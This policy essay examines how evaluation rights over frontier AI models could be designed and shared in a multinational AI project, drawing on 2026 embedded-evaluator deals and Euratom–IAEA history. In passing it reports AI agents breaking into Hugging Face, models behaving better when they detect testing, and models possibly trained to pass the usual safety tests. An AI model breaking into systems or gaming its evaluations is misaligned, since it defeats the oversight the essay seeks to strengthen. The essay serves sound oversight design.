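A regulator can act against a dangerous model only if somebody finds out that it is dangerous. An evaluation right entitles its holder to look for dangerous abilities or behaviour on agreed terms. Depending on the treaty, those terms could range from an afternoon with a finished chatbot to a year inside the laboratory with the power to stop work.

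### The parts of an evaluation right

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Only the one about to go on sale | Every major version, including those for internal use |
| Timing | A few days before release | From early in training |
| Access | Questions through the ordinary service | The model's written reasoning, training records, staff and supervised work on the weights |
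| Testers | The developer chooses and pays them | Somebody else chooses them and guarantees their budget |
| Publication | Only with the developer's consent | Testers publish, and can openly dispute any cuts |
| Consequence | Advice | Work stops until the testers are satisfied |

The version tested and the timing of the test matter because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that the company gave to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that the pre-release tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI suspended access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that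 tests of a final version couldn't have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Deeper access helps because some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. This is hard to notice from the answers alone, so testers have a better chance if they can also read the model's reasoning, search the records of earlier runs and question the staff. To measure some abilities, testers have to alter the model, for example by training away its refusals to see what it could teach a criminal. They can do this on the project's machines without having their own copy of the weights.

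Testers also need time. After the Hugging Face attack, two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated OpenAI with a researcher from another group. They spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

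A developer can let testers publish their conclusions but withhold the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main findings on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version of Anthropic's own August risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called it plausible that the factor was above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A junior partner that received only the public version would be too confident that the factor was below 2.

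Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for keeping details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from partners who own the model. Heavy cuts can also be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, apart from exceptions it marked, left out nothing important to its conclusions.

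The consequence of a failed test is the hardest part to write into a treaty, because the treaty has to define failure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the usual tests. Even testers with good access may get a result that is neither a pass nor a fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

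The partners could avoid part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the project, as the French nuclear regulator did with ITER. Engineers would have to convince the testers that the next step was safe before taking it. METR (2026) made this kind of judgement in May, when it said an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, but METR had no power to make the company wait.

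### Where testing stood in late 2026

Government AI institutes test models mostly by agreement with the companies. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes and several private laboratories, and had given outside assessors both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the British institute also spent months trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, using tools that aren't available to the public.

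The American institute was weaker in one respect, because developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute under the testing scheme described in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The EU has more power, at least on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do it, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

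On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside testers "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), these embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

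On 29 September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a White House document. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The agreement is voluntary, and no common rules set how much an auditor must be able to see.

As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the much better terms Anthropic announced for METR on 15 October. OpenAI named four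 assessors on 16 November. Two of them published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legal papers and model design | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and selected tests and records |
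| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow cuts | Two reports, and OpenAI can request cuts | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |

The other two assessors at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, although that was the first task in Amodei's proposal.

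Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo's team must also involve the company before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and no assessor can read the staff's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of testing and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's uncut report.

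Employees may still be cautious about talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Other governments want legal duties. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also want UN members to consider an international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India didn't sign.

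These absences would matter in a joint project because the partners couldn't assume they already agreed on mandatory tests. Of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, at least Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, but the United States, Britain and Japan did not. EFAI's founders are also divided: Germany, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but France didn't. A government may stay out for reasons unrelated to testing, such as the proposed UN role.

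### Four ways to assign the right

The partners could divide testing by contribution, give every partner the same right, leave the work to an independent body, or also admit outside states that the model could harm. Suppose the project sets aside 100 days of testing on a new model, and the model has one dangerous flaw that a tester takes 50 days to find on average. If the tester is equally likely to find it on any day, the chance of finding it within d days is

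1 − e^(−d/50).

If testing time followed contributions, a partner that paid 2% of the costs would get two of the 100 days and have a 4% chance of finding the flaw, while a partner that paid 52% would have a 65% chance. If nine partners divided the time equally, each would get about 11 days and have a 20% chance. An independent body with all 100 days would have an 86% chance.

The chance that somebody finds the flaw is 86% in all three cases, provided the testers are equally good and don't repeat one another's work. How testing time is divided mainly affects who knows about the flaw. If time is allotted by contribution, the largest partner has a 25% chance of being the only one to find it. That partner may also lose the most income from a delay, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. With equal shares, each partner has about a 3% chance of being the only one to find the flaw.

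| Assignment | What a partner that paid 2% could find out | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution | Very little, unless larger partners share their results | Nothing by itself |
| Equally | Some flaws, and more if it has a specialised institute | A release for a short time, if every partner can call a pause |
| Independent body | Whatever the body reports to all partners | Nothing by itself, but the body could halt work |
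| Outside states as well | The same, plus what outsiders discover | The same, with more governments to raise an alarm |

How much a country paid is a poor basis for deciding whether it may test the models, because the amount doesn't indicate how well the country can find flaws or how badly those flaws could hurt it.

Equal testing rights bring in more methods, languages and concerns. But two days, or even eleven, may barely be enough for a team to learn how the system works, and a small country may lack the specialists to test it. Any partner that could block a release permanently could also demand a contract or extra computing time in return for its consent. The treaty could therefore let each partner call one pause per model, perhaps for two weeks, if it hands over its evidence. Independent testers would repeat the test during the pause, and only they could extend the pause.

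An independent body can hire specialists and follow a model from the start of training. Small partners gain the most, because they get test results they couldn't have produced alone. They would need a guarantee that the body sends every partner the same report on the same day, and the right to request particular tests. The main weakness is that all the partners would rely on one team and miss whatever it misses, so the body should pay a second team to check some of its results.

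Outside states have a claim to test the models because much of the harm could fall on them. Kenya, for example, belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that Scale AI's announcement describes, but isn't among the founders in Forethought's plan. Kenyan testers might be the best people to check whether a model helps fraudsters who write in Swahili. They could work on the project's machines under the same security rules as everyone else. The partners are unlikely to let an outside state block a release on its own, but they could agree that a serious finding from such a state would trigger the same two-week pause.

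### When Euratom's inspectors met the IAEA's

In the 1970s European governments argued over whether an inspectorate belonging to a group of partner states could replace one accountable to countries worldwide. Euratom, the nuclear community that six European states founded in 1957, had its own inspectors, who could enter civil nuclear sites and check that operators used uranium and plutonium as declared. They had no authority over material for defence, which suited France because it had a nuclear weapons programme.

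The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). France didn't join the treaty. The other five Euratom members signed it, but said they wouldn't ratify until the IAEA and Euratom had agreed on terms.

The five thought a second set of inspections was unnecessary because Euratom's checks were already international. They also thought more visitors would interrupt work and might carry industrial secrets to competitors. German companies objected to checks that their French rivals would escape. The Soviet Union, which worried above all about a West German bomb, replied that inspections among allies amounted to self-inspection. An early American draft of the treaty would have accepted "equivalent" safeguards, but Moscow refused.

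Under the compromise signed in April 1973, operators reported their stocks to Euratom, which checked the figures and passed them to the IAEA. The IAEA verified Euratom's findings and took account of how well Euratom's system worked, but it kept the right to make its own measurements. Its inspectors usually came at the same time as Euratom's and could often watch their work instead of repeating it. If the IAEA couldn't confirm that all the material was still in peaceful use, its board could report this to the UN Security Council.

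The two inspectorates kept arguing over how much the IAEA could learn by watching. They formed joint teams for some sensitive plants. In 1992 they agreed to share more equipment and tasks, though each would still draw its own conclusions.

An AI project could divide testing in a similar way. Its own testers would work beside the engineers every day, and an outside body would check their findings and repeat a sample of the tests. This would cost less than two complete teams and expose fewer secrets. The outside body would need the right to make its own measurements, because otherwise it would only be reviewing documents the owners had written.

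The comparison with nuclear inspection fails in two ways. First, two inspectors can weigh the same container of uranium and compare the numbers, but two test teams may get different results from the same model without either having made a mistake. Second, the Soviet Union could insist on outside inspection because the treaty needed its support. Most countries outside an AI project would not have comparable leverage, though a group that controlled chip supplies or large markets might.

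The inspectors' experience does contain a warning about which models to cover. Safeguards in the 1970s concentrated on material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. An AI project that declared only its release candidates could hide its most capable models in the same way. METR's November report on Anthropic concerned exactly such models, since unreleased systems were behind most of the gains, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

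A similar delay would also be hard for an AI project to accept. The compromise took effect in February 1977, nearly seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. An AI project would have trained several generations of models in that time, so its partners should agree on how to divide testing before the first large training run.

### How bargaining could weaken the right

Partners could keep a right to test in the treaty but agree to limits that make it much less useful, such as secrecy grades. Under the Centre for Future Generations' two-tier plan, a partial member could test the harmless models but not the ones it had most reason to fear. The project could avoid this by clearing individual testers instead of whole governments, so that two people from a small country could work at the secure site even if their ministry couldn't host the model weights.

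Restrictions on testers can have a similar effect. Reuters reports that the AI companies have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and stopping people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures make sense because testers could carry secrets to a competitor. But few people can test a frontier model well, so if the project also barred its testers from working elsewhere at the same time, it might have to choose between inexperienced testers and none.

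Funding can also put pressure on testers, though less visibly. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access and computing from developers, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Testers in a shared project could similarly depend on funding from ministries that expect income from the model. Giving them a fixed percentage of the project's budget for several years would protect them better than an annual grant.

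A partner might also trade away its right to test. Suppose the project offers a government early use of a new model, worth €300 million to its economy, if it agrees to test only the final version. Testing earlier versions would have prevented an expected €100 million of harm in that country and €900 million elsewhere. By accepting, the government gains €200 million, but the world as a whole loses €700 million. If the host makes the same offer to each partner in turn, all may accept. The treaty should therefore forbid partners to trade or waive their testing rights, much as labour law stops workers from selling their right to a safe workplace.

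Outside institutes could lose their role without anybody deciding to remove them. The British institute can criticise an OpenAI model at little cost to the British treasury. If Britain owned part of the model, the same criticism could reduce the government's income and embarrass the minister who had joined the project. Officials could also classify the test results.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Anthropic's evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A partner government's institute wouldn't meet that standard, because the government would own a share of the project. The institute could still do useful tests, and it would know the project well, but the partners shouldn't count it as independent.

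Private testers would have less leverage too. OpenAI opened up to them after the Hugging Face attack had damaged its reputation, its rival had made a public pledge and it had signed the White House accord. California also sued the company in that period, and the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A project owned by several governments would face less competition, might be immune from such a lawsuit, and could cite national security when asked awkward questions.

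### What ownership could add

One reason for the opposite view is that a company can easily withdraw a favour. Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Governments are in a similar position. In August 2026 the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in the June suspension and no right of appeal. An institute that tests through the same service as other customers would lose access when they do.

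Partners in a joint project could write their rights into a treaty before anyone trained a model. Their testers could see the training data, try early versions and read the logs, and the project couldn't withhold these as trade secrets, because the partners would own them. They could also press for changes in training when they found a problem, which is the influence Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want partners to have.

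Chatham House argues that an international safety institute that didn't build the leading models would have to rely on companies to share data and designs they want to keep secret, and would learn about problems late. It also mentions a concern that such an institute would draw safety researchers away from the leading laboratories, where they could watch for risks most closely. A project that trained its own frontier model would have safety researchers and model developers working in the same place.

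This argument is convincing for a partner with a clear right to test and the staff to use it. A 2% partner without those could easily see less than METR's six people see at Anthropic, even though METR has no stake in the company. Owning a share of the project also wouldn't help a partner get access to other developers' models. If the project were behind the frontier, its members would know their own model thoroughly but still depend on American companies for access to more dangerous ones.

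Ownership and outside testing can also coexist. If the partners hired Anthropic to build the model, METR's team would already have desks, equipment and access to internal systems there, and the contract could require the company to keep the team on the same terms. Without that requirement, the governments might end some of the deepest outside access to a frontier developer when they took over.
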